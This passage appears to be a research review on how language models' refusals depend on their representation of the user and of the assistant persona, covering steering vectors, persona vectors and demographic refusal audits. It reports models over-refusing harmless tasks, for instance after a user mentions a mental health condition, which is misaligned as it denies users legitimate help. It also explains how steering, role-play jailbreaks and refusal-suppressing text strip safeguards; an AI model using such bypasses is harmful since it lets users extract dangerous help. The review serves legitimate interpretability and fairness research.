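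*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused harmless prompts more often when unverifiable claims of authority came first. The naive form of the judgment hypothesis predicts fewer refusals, because a legitimate professional purpose should make a request seem less harmful. The models may have treated the claims as suspect, which would still be a change in judgment. Or the legal language may have made refusal more likely without changing the judgment. A harm rating would help distinguish these explanations.

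The same claim had a much weaker effect in German than in French. This makes a stable judgment about the user's authority a less likely explanation, but it does not show whether the claim changed the models' judgment of harm or only their decision to refuse. To test this, the models could rate the harmfulness of the same prompts with and without the claim.

### Measuring both at once

A better experiment would pair each request with several descriptions of the user, one at a time, including an irrelevant description of equal length. For each pair, researchers would record the model's harm rating, the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction, the refusal reading at the end of the prompt, and whether the model refused. They should ask for the rating in a separate conversation, since answering a question about harm might make the model more cautious.

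The description should come before the request, so that the activation at the end of the instruction can reflect it. Researchers should also check the harmfulness direction within each category of risk, since Zhao and colleagues found that it varies more between categories than the refusal direction does.

The harmfulness reading and the refusal rate could both change without one causing the other. To test this, researchers could hold the harmfulness reading at its value for the request without user information, using the same kind of edit that can fix an activation's position along the refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses the burglar's requests 70% of the time and the apprentice's 30%. If holding the reading fixed for both reduces the gap from 40 points to 10, about three quarters of the effect depends on judged harm as measured along the harmfulness direction. If the gap stays at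 40, either the user affects refusal in some other way or the harmfulness direction doesn't capture the part of the judgment that affects refusal.

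## Is it the model's view of the user that changes, or the assistant's own character?

Both the judgment hypothesis and the decision hypothesis assume that steering with a "selfish user" vector changes how the model represents the user. Steering might instead change the assistant persona, the model's own character. A more obliging assistant would answer more requests from everybody, even if its view of this user stayed the same. There is good evidence that editing the assistant persona changes refusal, and no experiment seems to have shown that a user vector leaves that persona unchanged. Some results do favour the explanation that the model's view of the user changes, because they go in the opposite direction from what a change in the assistant should produce.

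### What "I" and "you" refer to

Ghandeharioun and colleagues built their user vectors using first-person questions, such as "Do I look for evidence to support my beliefs?", as if the user were testing how well someone knew them. The refusal vector came from questions such as "Do you see it fit to respond?", where "you" is the model.

Only a pronoun makes the first vector about the user. The activations came from the answer, "(A)" or "(B)", where the assistant would normally be speaking. At that point they could represent "the user looks for evidence", "I look for evidence", or only the idea of looking for evidence. Averaging over 100 questions doesn't remove the ambiguity, because every question has it.

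Models may not store the user's traits and the assistant's traits separately. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as "brave" or "patient", and trained probes to find where the model represented these traits. The model used one set of directions for the character in the current description and another, largely unrelated set for the previous character. The same pattern appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and when they described themselves, with no separate set of directions for either speaker.

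If selfishness works like this, adding a selfish vector to the user's tokens would make the model represent the user as selfish, while adding it to the assistant's tokens would make the assistant selfish. Ghandeharioun and colleagues added their vectors at every position, which would do both. But Bogdan and Lindsey studied mostly invented characters, and their probes may have missed other ways the model distinguishes the two speakers.

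Some directions do distinguish between speakers. *The Pain Axis* (2026) examines a direction for pain in 25 models. Conversations in which the model was harmed scored +0.45 on this direction, and those in which the other speaker suffered scored −0.62. When the researchers relabelled the speakers "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and varied their identities, harm still scored between +0.57 and +0.60. The direction therefore seems to track harm to whoever is about to reply, who is usually but not necessarily the assistant.

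### The test of whether the vectors changed the user

To check their vectors, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Llama 2 complete sentences such as "The statement that you exhibit selfish characteristics is". Adding a vector generally made "true" more likely, and subtracting it made "false" more likely. Before the sentence, the conversation contained only a system prompt describing Llama as a truthful chat assistant and the user's message, "Hi."

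The sentence is in the assistant's turn, so "you" should mean the user. But the system prompt has just used "you" for the assistant, and the model could confuse the two. Even if it doesn't, the result has other explanations. A vector that represents selfishness without attributing it to anyone could make "true" more likely after any sentence about selfishness. And because "Yes" was always the answer that fitted the persona, the vectors may encourage agreement, which would favour "true" after any statement.

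Repeating the test with different sentences would help. With the selfish vector added, the model could complete each of these:

| "The statement that … is" | What a rise in "true" would suggest |
|---|---|
| "you exhibit selfish characteristics" | The user seems more selfish, or one of the explanations below applies |
| "I exhibit selfish characteristics" | The assistant persona has changed |
| "your neighbour exhibits selfish characteristics" | The vector represents selfishness in general |
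| "you exhibit curious characteristics" | The vector encourages agreement |

A vector that specifically represents a selfish user should affect the first sentence much more than the other three.

The researchers also applied the vector only to the user's tokens in this test, not to every position as in the refusal experiment. Even a perfect result would not show what the vector does at the tokens where the assistant's answer begins.

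One of Llama's outputs suggests that the selfish vector may affect the assistant. When the researchers subtracted it from the neutral words "They are likely to", Llama wrote that "they" would ask before accessing files or connecting to the internet, explain their capabilities, and offer to schedule appointments and send messages. This describes an AI assistant much better than a user. However, the paper doesn't include Llama's output without steering, and a chat model may describe an assistant by default when the prompt doesn't say who "they" are.

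### Traits with opposite effects

The direction of an effect can also help distinguish the two explanations. Adding an unlawful vector should increase refusals if it changes the model's view of the user, because an unlawful user gives the model a reason to refuse. It should decrease refusals if it changes the assistant's own character, because an unlawful assistant should have fewer scruples about answering. In Llama 2, adding the vector lowered the response rate and subtracting it raised the rate, which fits a change in the model's view of the user.

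The selfish vector had the largest effect in that experiment, but we would expect the effect to be in the same direction under either explanation. Adding the vector could increase refusals by making the model see the user as selfish and therefore more suspicious, or by making the assistant itself selfish and less willing to help. Subtracting it could reduce refusals by making the user seem more trustworthy or the assistant more obliging. An obliging character can have a large effect by itself. *Persona Non Grata* reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to most harmful requests when steered to be conscientious and agreeable.

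The results from Gemma 7B fit less well with the idea that the vectors change the model's view of the user. Adding the power-seeking vector made Gemma answer more requests, as we might expect if the assistant had become power-seeking. The unlawful vector made no difference. A shared "Yes" component could also explain the power-seeking result, so it isn't strong evidence for a change in the assistant either.

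### Measuring the assistant persona

To find out whether a user vector changes the assistant, researchers need a separate measure of the assistant's character. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to suppress it, then compared the activations. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the formula:

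persona vector = mean(activations while showing the trait) − mean(activations while suppressing it)

The activations come from the model's own answers, so there is less doubt about whose trait the vector represents. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen's group found vectors for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and researchers can use such vectors to predict and control this change.

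The *assistant axis* measures how far the model is from its default character. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate, and answer 240 questions in each role. They also collected answers from the models' default persona:

assistant axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(all the roles)

A model's position on this axis doesn't identify its character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Steering the model toward the assistant end made role-play attacks much less successful. The steered model usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, so refusal rates alone would miss most of this effect.

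A user's messages can move the assistant along this axis. Lu and colleagues predicted the position of each answer from the meaning of the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation. Technical questions and editing tasks kept the models close to the default assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner experience moved them away.

This also complicates experiments with stated identities, because a sentence such as "I've just lost my job" may change both the model's view of the user and the assistant's character. In the distress experiment on Qwen3-8B, very little of the change in refusal came from movement along the refusal direction, so a shift in the assistant persona could explain part of it. But the shifts Lu and colleagues studied led to more harmful answers, not more refusals.

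Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model also uses the axis to represent the user while reading the user's messages. They tested this with a conversation that gradually leads Qwen3-32B to claim consciousness, keeping the model near the assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. On the user's tokens, its position was nearly the same as in an unedited conversation. If the user's messages were the same in both conversations, though, their wording alone could explain the similar positions.

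In another experiment, they edited the activations that the model had stored for its own earlier answers and left those for the user's messages unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a "language model" all ten times afterwards. The assistant persona therefore seems to depend partly on the assistant's own earlier tokens. Both experiments are preliminary and used one model.

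### Refusal under a compliant assistant persona

Zhong and Li provide the most direct evidence that the assistant persona affects refusal. They wrote eight system instructions asking for complete, direct answers and eight asking for evasive ones. They generated answers to 15 questions under these instructions and built a *compliant* vector from the difference in activations between the two sets at the last prompt token. They then added the vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and gave each model 313 harmful requests.

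In Llama, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The researchers then tried to restore it, either by adding the refusal direction or by projecting out the compliant direction. In this table, "earlier" and "later" refer to layers relative to the one where they added the compliant vector:

| Intervention | Llama: refusal | Llama: bypass | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
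| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| + refusal direction, earlier | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| + refusal direction, two layers later | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| + refusal direction, two and four layers later | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
| Compliant direction projected out two layers earlier | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| Compliant direction projected out at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
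| Compliant direction projected out two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Compliant direction projected out four layers later | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Random direction projected out two layers later | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

The compliant vector removed Llama's refusals, but most of its answers still did not provide harmful help. Of these answers, 56.2% were labeled degenerate, a category that covers incoherent, off-topic and other answers that are neither refusals nor flagged as harmful. The steered model answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently, and 25.9% of Qwen's answers were degenerate even without steering, so the category may include many ordinary answers that avoid harmful content without using a stock refusal phrase.

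Zhong and Li argue that the compliant persona direction isn't just the reverse of the refusal direction, because the cosine between them was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The compliant direction also had little in common with the assistant axis (cosines of 0.10 and 0.13). But a long vector can have a small cosine with the refusal direction and still push strongly against it. With invented numbers, a vector of length 20 and a cosine of −0.18 moves the activation by −3.6 along the refusal direction. If harmful and harmless requests are 4 apart on that direction, this would nearly cancel the difference. Removing the refusal component from the compliant vector before steering would show how much that component contributes to the effect.

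They conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal in late layers, after the model has already computed it. Part of their evidence is that adding the refusal direction in early layers did not restore refusals, while adding it in late layers partly did. The early-layer result is hard to interpret. Almost all of those answers counted as bypassing refusal, but they scored only 0.01 on a scale of harmful information from 0 to 3, compared with 0.61 for the compliant vector alone. They may therefore have been refusals in unusual words or text that the safety classifier misjudged.

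The results from projecting out the compliant direction also need care. The 96.8% looks like the strongest, but it comes from the layer where the researchers added the vector. If u is the compliant direction with length 1 and β is the amount they added, then projecting it out at the same layer gives:

(h + βu) − ((h + βu)·u)u = h − (h·u)u

The β disappears, so the result is the same as without steering. The return to 96.8% shows only that Llama still refuses without its natural component along u. Projecting out the direction two layers earlier could not have removed the added vector, because it had not yet been added.

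The 85.9% from two layers later is better evidence, because by then the intervening layers could have passed the vector's effect on to other directions. Removing the compliant direction still restored most refusals, so most of the effect still depended on that direction. Four layers later, the same edit restored only about half. The random direction is a weak control because it is almost at right angles to the compliant vector, so projecting it out removes almost none of that vector. Projecting out another persona vector that the model uses just as strongly would be a harder test.

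It is also doubtful whether "compliant" is a persona. One of the positive instructions told the model not to replace answers with refusals, and several of the negative ones told it to refuse or withhold information. The vector may therefore represent the decision to answer more than any character that would lead to it. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found several directions that control refusal, and the compliant vector could be related to them. Zhong and Li also built vectors for traits that aren't defined in terms of refusal, such as hostile and patient, but used only the compliant vector in their safety tests.

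Their appendix also defines a *user-persona* vector for each trait. They say the assistant's vector comes from an "I am X" framing and the user's from "You are X". Yet one of the instructions they list for the compliant assistant begins with "You are", which shows that the pronouns are easy to mix up. They used the difference between the two vectors to set the length of their steering vectors, but they report no refusal test with the user vectors. The fall from 97.4% to 1.6% is therefore strong evidence that something on the assistant's side can control refusal, but not evidence about the user representation.

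### Refusal also depends on which persona is active

Giving the model any identity may reduce refusals, whatever its traits. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, had gpt-oss-120B repeat a classic psychology experiment in which participants divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In one version of the task, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona. It refused 2.5% of the time when given a sentence describing it as warm and cooperative, and 1.9% when the sentence described it as skeptical and independent.

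Opposite characters had nearly the same effect, so agreeableness is unlikely to be the reason. Having any identity might be enough, or any extra sentence in the system prompt might have worked. Bose points out that a name without traits would be a useful control. The task is very different from a request for dangerous information. Still, an experiment that describes the user should include an irrelevant description, since having any description could matter more than its content.

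The same direction can also have different effects under different personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict how much they preferred each task. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 higher than harmful ones on average with the default assistant, but 1.15 lower with an evil persona. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model still scored harmless tasks higher, so the words of the conversation don't easily explain the reversal.

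Gilg and colleagues found that steering along the probe's direction changed which tasks the model chose under every persona they tested. But on open-ended prompts, steering made the evil persona more evil and had no measurable effect on the default assistant's evilness. They also report that steering along this direction can override refusals of harmful requests. Researchers should therefore test a user vector under more than one assistant persona before attributing a fixed effect to it. For example, a model that has adopted a criminal persona may respond the same way whether or not the user is a criminal.

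Role-play attacks change the assistant persona through the prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that when these attacks succeed, the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests while reading them, but the difference weakens where the answer begins. The attacks therefore seem to change the model's decision to refuse rather than its judgment of harm.

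Playing a role doesn't always replace the assistant, though. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), four role-play personas kept much of the assistant's internal representation, while characters in stories did not keep its typical behavioural traits. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which an assistant playing a villain still refused harmful requests, but a model with a more deeply induced villain persona did not.

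### Crossing user and assistant vectors

A better experiment would build separate vectors for the same trait in the user and in the assistant, then steer with each alone and with both together. Unlawfulness would be a good choice because it should have opposite effects in the two cases. The user vector could come from conversations in which only the user's lawfulness varies and the assistant's replies stay the same. The assistant vector could come from the model's own answers to identical user messages, as with persona vectors.

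The researchers would add the user vector only to the user's tokens and the assistant vector only to the assistant's. These invented refusal rates show how the results could distinguish three possibilities:

| Unlawful vector added | Each vector changes only its own target | Both vectors change the assistant | An unlawful assistant ignores who the user is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
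| User only | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Assistant only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 50% | 15% | 30% |

The second row separates a change in the model's view of the user from a change in the assistant's character. The last row shows whether the effect of that view depends on the assistant's character. Experiments that steer only one of the two can't detect this.

Refusal rates alone wouldn't be enough to answer this, since a vector could change both the model's view of the user and the assistant's character. Researchers should also ask the model questions that reveal its view of the user, and measure the assistant's character from its answers and its position on the assistant axis. If the user vector changes both, they could repeat the test while holding the activations on the assistant's tokens at their unsteered values along the persona vector and the assistant axis. Any remaining effect on refusals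 would be better evidence that the vector acts through the model's view of the user.

They could also check whether a direction depends on who is speaking. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares the activations for the same text as the model's own message and as the user's:

difference = activation as the assistant's message − activation as the user's message

If a sentence such as "I keep whatever I find" has the same projection onto a selfish vector whether the user or the assistant says it, the vector represents a selfish speaker and can't by itself distinguish the two roles. If the projections differ greatly, the vector depends on the role, but it might then represent the role more than the selfishness. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) treats the user role as a separate direction, which researchers could remove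 before steering again. Kumar and colleagues took a similar precaution when they projected the assistant axis out of the persona directions they were comparing.

Zhong and Li's method already produces matching user and assistant vectors, so a first version would not need new techniques. The compliant trait would be a poor choice, because it is unclear what a compliant user would be like. Their hostile and patient traits make sense for both speakers, and the definitions of those traits don't mention refusal.

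## Are some groups of users refused more than others?

Chat models have refused the same requests more often from some groups of users than from others. The groups were defined by traits such as gender, ethnicity and favourite football team, which give no reason to distrust a user, as selfishness or lawlessness might. The gaps in refusal rates vary a great deal between models and with how the model is told who the user is. Almost all the evidence comes from comparing answers, so it is largely unknown whether the model's representation of the user causes the gaps.

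### ChatGPT in 2024

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. They had it write five short biographies for each group, in which users introduce themselves. The groups were men and women, four ethnic groups, three age groups, liberals and conservatives, and fans of each of the National Football League's 32 teams.

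Each conversation began with a biography, followed by one of 105 requests. Of these, 45 asked for "censored information", based on what OpenAI's terms of service restricted. The other 60 asked for political arguments or proposals, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some of 22 sample users but not for all, so the refusal rates are higher than ordinary users would have seen. GPT-4o classified the answers, counting a polite change of subject as a refusal.

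The user's politics had the largest effect. The model refused 44% of right-leaning requests when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. For left-leaning requests, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. The researchers call this sycophancy, because the model was more likely to argue for what the user already believed. Averaged over both kinds of request, the refusal rates were similar, at 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals.

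For the other groups, the paper shows refusal rates only in a chart, but we can recover the gaps from its analysis of variance. The total of more than 225,000 requests implies that the researchers ran each pairing of a biography and a request ten times. For two groups with N such pairings between them, and a sum of squares SS for the difference between the groups:

gap = 2 × √(SS / N) refusals in ten

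For women and men asking for censored information, N is 2 × 5 × 45 = 450 and SS is 12.8. The gap is 0.34 refusals in ten, or 3.4 percentage points. The same formula gives 28 and 32 points for the political gaps, which matches the published rates. These are the results for censored information:

| Refused more often | Refused less often | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Asian-American | Hispanic or Latino | 13.7 |
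| Asian-American | White | 11.8 |
| Asian-American | Black | 8.7 |
| Aged 35–44 | Aged 55–64 | 8.2 |
| Aged 13–17 | Aged 55–64 | 6.3 |
| Women | Men | 3.4 |

The model refused the oldest users less often than the teenagers or the middle group. It refused the middle group about 2 points more often than the teenagers, but this difference was not significant. Li and colleagues summarise the result as more refusals for younger users, which is true only when comparing the oldest group with the other two.

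The demographic gaps in the table could partly reflect the particular five biographies used for each group, rather than the group itself. For instance, the Asian-American biographies always named the country the family came from, while those of Black and white users didn't always do so. The researchers also compared two sets of biographies for Black users, and two for white users. Refusal rates differed significantly between sets describing the same group on requests for censored information, but not on political requests. The gap between women and men is the least certain, because it is small and based on only ten biographies.

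The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than any other team's fans for all three kinds of request. It refused them 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on requests for censored information, 7% more on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones. With 32 teams, the same one is unlikely to be refused most all three times by chance. But all three results came from the same five biographies, so the cause may be some detail in them rather than the team.

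The researchers also asked whether the model treats groups as if they had a political position. Two users can have the same overall refusal rate but get refusals on different requests, so they compared the patterns:

score = average correlation with conservatives' refusals − average correlation with liberals' refusals

A higher score means that the model treated a user more like a declared conservative. Men scored higher than women, and scores rose with age. Among ethnic groups, white users scored highest and Black users lowest. These differences match how the groups vote in the United States. Fans of teams with more conservative supporters also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Li and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT appears to infer a likely ideology from a user's background. This is plausible, but the model could produce the same pattern by responding to words associated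 with conservatives, without inferring anything about the person. There is a similar debate over whether probes detect a user model or only words.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that Claude withheld information more often from users with less education. It also reports that every model tested gave less accurate answers to users with less education or weaker English.

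Ghandeharioun and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards demographic personas, using the same method as for the selfish user. They built vectors for religions, ethnic groups, five gender identities, and supporters of American parties and presidents. They published the response rates only in charts and reported no test of whether any two groups differed. With 100 requests and a response rate near 40%, two groups would have to differ by about 14 points before we could rule out chance in a simple comparison. A demographic vector would also need a clearly larger effect than the coffee vector. The experiment is therefore more useful as a method than as evidence about which groups the model favours.

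### Do the gaps persist in newer models?

Some models refuse certain groups of users more than others, but the gaps differ between models, and many newer models refuse so rarely that any gap is small. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured refusals of harmless tasks in prompts that contained a persona. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3 8B 23%, while later Llama 3 models hardly ever refused. In the Gemma series, refusals rose instead, with Gemma 2 9B refusing 13% of the time, more than earlier Gemma models. Prompts of this kind often give the persona to the model instead of the user, so the figures mostly show how much refusal rates depend on the model.

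*Framing the Narrative* (2026) is an audit of more recent models, in which questions on political topics followed a user's biography. Five of the models refused at least 1% of the time:

| Model | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% |

Both Llama models refused users with conservative-sounding profiles more often than those with liberal-sounding ones, whatever the topic. Llama 3.1 8B refused the conservative-sounding users 34.6% of the time, 1.6 times the rate for the liberal-sounding ones, which works out to about 22%. GPT-3.5, by contrast, refused users on each side more often only when they asked for the other side's arguments.

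In the closed models, the topic of the question affected refusals most. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of questions about abortion, but only 4.5% about Gaza and 2.5% about Ukraine. In Gemini, refusal rates differed by less than 5 percentage points between groups for every user attribute. But Gemini's overall refusal rate was only 5.4%, so a 5-point threshold would miss one group being refused more than twice as often as another, such as 7% of the time compared with 3%.

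Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment on OpenAI's current models with the same biographies and requests. GPT-6 Luna's low rate doesn't show whether the old gaps are gone, because the earlier researchers selected requests on which their model was inconsistent.

Groups can also be refused at different rates when the refusals are not about safety. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response to each. One version of the prompt first stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Compared with the white user, Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the Singaporean user.

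But the researchers counted any failure to complete the task as a refusal. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright refusals, and the white user got more of those than any other user (15). The rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt. The Black user got 630 of these, on roughly 29% of his requests. Having to ask twice is worse service, and the prompts differed only in the stated identity. But a request for the full prompt suggests that Gemma misunderstood the task rather than considered the user or the topic dangerous.

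Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which failures almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English and stated no identity. Their control suggests that most of this drop came from leaving out the biography. When no identity was stated, Gemma produced 95 soft refusals for instructions in plain American English, 116 for African American Vernacular English and 16 for Singaporean English.

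### Agents told of a mental health condition

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) used AgentHarm, the benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, to separate the effect of including any user biography from the effect of what the biography says. Eight models were given 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task. In the second, the user also mentioned working as a project coordinator and enjoying books, films and occasional travel. In the third, the user added one sentence to that biography, "I have a mental health condition."

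The table gives refusal rates for six of the models, in the order no biography, biography, and biography with the disclosure:

| Model | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3%, 27.8%, 32.4% | 88.6%, 90.3%, 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8%, 38.1%, 46.0% | 94.3%, 94.9%, 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4%, 13.1%, 15.9% | 86.9%, 87.5%, 89.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.4%, 15.3%, 15.9% | 48.9%, 52.8%, 59.1% |
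| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0%, 0.0%, 1.1% | 35.2%, 38.1%, 43.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6%, 0.6%, 0.0% | 47.7%, 56.8%, 61.9% |

On harmless tasks, the Claude models refused more with the ordinary biography, and more again with the disclosure. But more than half of the total rise in Haiku and Opus came from the biography, and only that step was clearly significant by itself. The disclosure added 8 points in Opus (p = 0.013, or 0.10 after correcting for testing eight models). The smaller increases in Haiku and Sonnet weren't significant even before the correction. Since refusals rose with the disclosure in all three models, a real effect is fairly plausible but not established.

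The Claude models already refused nearly all harmful tasks, so their refusal rates had little room to rise. The clearest rises were in DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Flash, which hardly ever refused harmless tasks, so extra caution might be a benefit for them. But in Opus 4.5, a few sentences about the user's work, hobbies and health raised the share of harmless tasks refused from just over a quarter to nearly half. GPT 5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro were exceptions on harmful tasks, because they refused more with the biography but slightly less when the disclosure was added to it. GPT 5-mini went from 44.3% to 50.0% and then 47.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 61.9% to 65.3% and then 62.5%. When Yildirim put text designed to suppress refusals before the harmful tasks, DeepSeek refused none of them under any condition, so any caution the biography had produced in it was easy to undo.

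To test whether the effect was specific to mental health, Yildirim replaced the last sentence with one about a chronic health condition or a physical disability. Refusals did not differ significantly between these disclosures after correction. But the test covered only Sonnet, GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek, not Haiku and Opus, where the effect on harmless tasks was largest. It also didn't include a neutral sentence for comparison, such as one about owning a bicycle.

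Yildirim does not attribute the results to stigma. The models might treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a separate safety filter might react to the words "mental health", or any personal text before a task might distract a model from its instructions. The last explanation best fits the effect of the ordinary biography.

### The same group, described in different ways

All these refusal studies announce the user's identity, usually in a sentence or two before the request. Real users seldom introduce themselves like this. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested whether it matters how a model learns about the user. They used six cues:

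- a typical name, in the system prompt or in the user's message
- an explicit statement of the attribute, in either place
- an earlier conversation, written by a real person or by a language model playing one

The researchers tested these cues on seven models and collected over 10 million answers to questions on topics including health, law, salaries and politics. They measured the answers, not refusals. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and three attributes (age, gender and ethnicity).

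Groups differed significantly in only 1 of the 24 comparisons when the cue was a name in the system prompt, but in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. They differed in 9 when the cue was a conversation written by real people, the most natural cue. At least one other cue led to exactly the same differences between groups in only 2 of those 9 comparisons.

Which group was favored could also depend on how the user's ethnicity was indicated. When judging who was at fault in a dispute posted on Reddit, models tended to be more accurate for Black users than for white users if the cue was an earlier conversation, but less accurate if the prompt stated the user's ethnicity. An audit that used only one of these cues could report a bias against either group, depending on which cue it used.

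This is compatible with their other result, that answers under different cues were very strongly correlated (0.91 to 0.96), because most of that correlation comes from differences between the questions. Suppose models answer "yes" to three questions about 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. If one cue adds 3 points for women and another subtracts 3, the two sets of answers will still correlate almost perfectly, even though the gap between women and men has reversed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares how far each cue shifts a model's behaviour, which removes much of this effect, and finds only moderate correlations. It also reports that gaps between groups vary in size and direction depending on the cue.

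These results are a good reason to doubt that the gaps found with biographies apply to ordinary users. Weeber and colleagues warn that very explicit cues may lead researchers to overestimate how much models adapt to their users, perhaps because a model takes an unprompted statement of identity as a request to use it. But natural cues are also an imperfect test, because the researchers did not control the topics of the earlier conversations. The salary experiment with real conversations showed that topic can affect a model's advice more than the user's demographics do.

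A refusal audit could easily use the same design. It would describe each group through names, statements and real conversations, and count a gap in refusals as a property of the model only if it appeared with more than one of these methods. It would also need several biographies per group, because GPT-3.5 refused at different rates for two sets of biographies of the same group.

### Does the user representation carry the gaps?

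The audits can't answer this because the 2024 study of ChatGPT, *Framing the Narrative*, the dialect experiment and the mental health experiment all changed the prompt and compared the output.

Weeber and colleagues infer that models don't connect a user's name or past conversations to the internal representations that an explicit statement activates. That would explain why the cues have different effects, but the researchers didn't examine any activations. Earlier probe results are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on stated attributes did poorly on natural conversations, which fits this explanation. A result from Gemma 2 conflicts with it: a probe trained only on explicit introductions classified nearly all users with stereotypically Asian tastes as "Asian".

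Only two experiments have changed a model's representation of a user's demographics and counted refusals. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a set of demographic vectors, and Holmov and colleagues found that steering gender had no more effect than steering with a random vector. Neither experiment started with a gap in refusals between groups and tried to remove it, which is needed to answer this section's question.

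Llama 3.1 8B would be good for such a test because its weights are public and its refusal rates for conservative and liberal users differ by about 13 points. Researchers could leave the conservative biography in the prompt and steer the model's representation of the user's politics towards "liberal". If the refusal rate fell from about 35% towards 22%, and random vectors of equal length or edits to an unrelated representation did not lower it, the user representation would probably account for most of the gap. If the model's answers about the user changed but its refusals did not, the biography would have to affect refusals in some other way, perhaps through its political vocabulary.

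If cues about a user's group affect refusals by changing the model's representation of the user, developers could correct the gap in refusals for all of those cues by correcting it in that representation. If each cue affects refusals separately, fixing the gap for stated identities might leave it in place for names or dialects.

### When should refusal depend on the user?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the dependence of refusals on who the user seems to be as a problem to the extent that a model's judgment about dangerous requests ought to be "independent of the user's attributes". On this view, if instructions for a cyberattack are too dangerous to give to a selfish person, a model shouldn't give them to someone who seems altruistic either. One argument for this is that a model usually can't check who it is talking to. Li and colleagues point out that people could exploit biases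 like those in their study by posing as a more trusted kind of user. Posing wouldn't help them if the model ignored identity when deciding whether to refuse.

*Safe for Whom?* takes the opposite view, based on harm to the user. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice write profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation, chronic illness and how well a person copes with technology. Advice that is harmless for a client with low vulnerability may be dangerous for one with high vulnerability, so an assessment that ignores the client can rate the same answer safe for both.

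*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, notes that these services already restrict access by age, and argues that risk also varies meaningfully with a user's vulnerability. It warns that services can estimate or verify age but often have to infer vulnerability from sensitive signs of a user's mental health. The study therefore advises against lasting psychological profiles, and suggests that users might instead choose from a list of reasons for using the service. A model that infers vulnerability from a conversation does some of that profiling whether or not anyone stores the result.

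The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about dangerous information that a user could turn against other people, and the second is mainly about advice that could hurt the person asking. They do conflict when a user's situation affects the risk to others but the model can't verify that situation, as with the locksmith's apprentice. A model that accepts the apprentice's claim will help honest apprentices, but also burglars who make the same claim. How much weight the claim deserves depends on how much damage a false one could do, which is probably not much for a question about a common lock.

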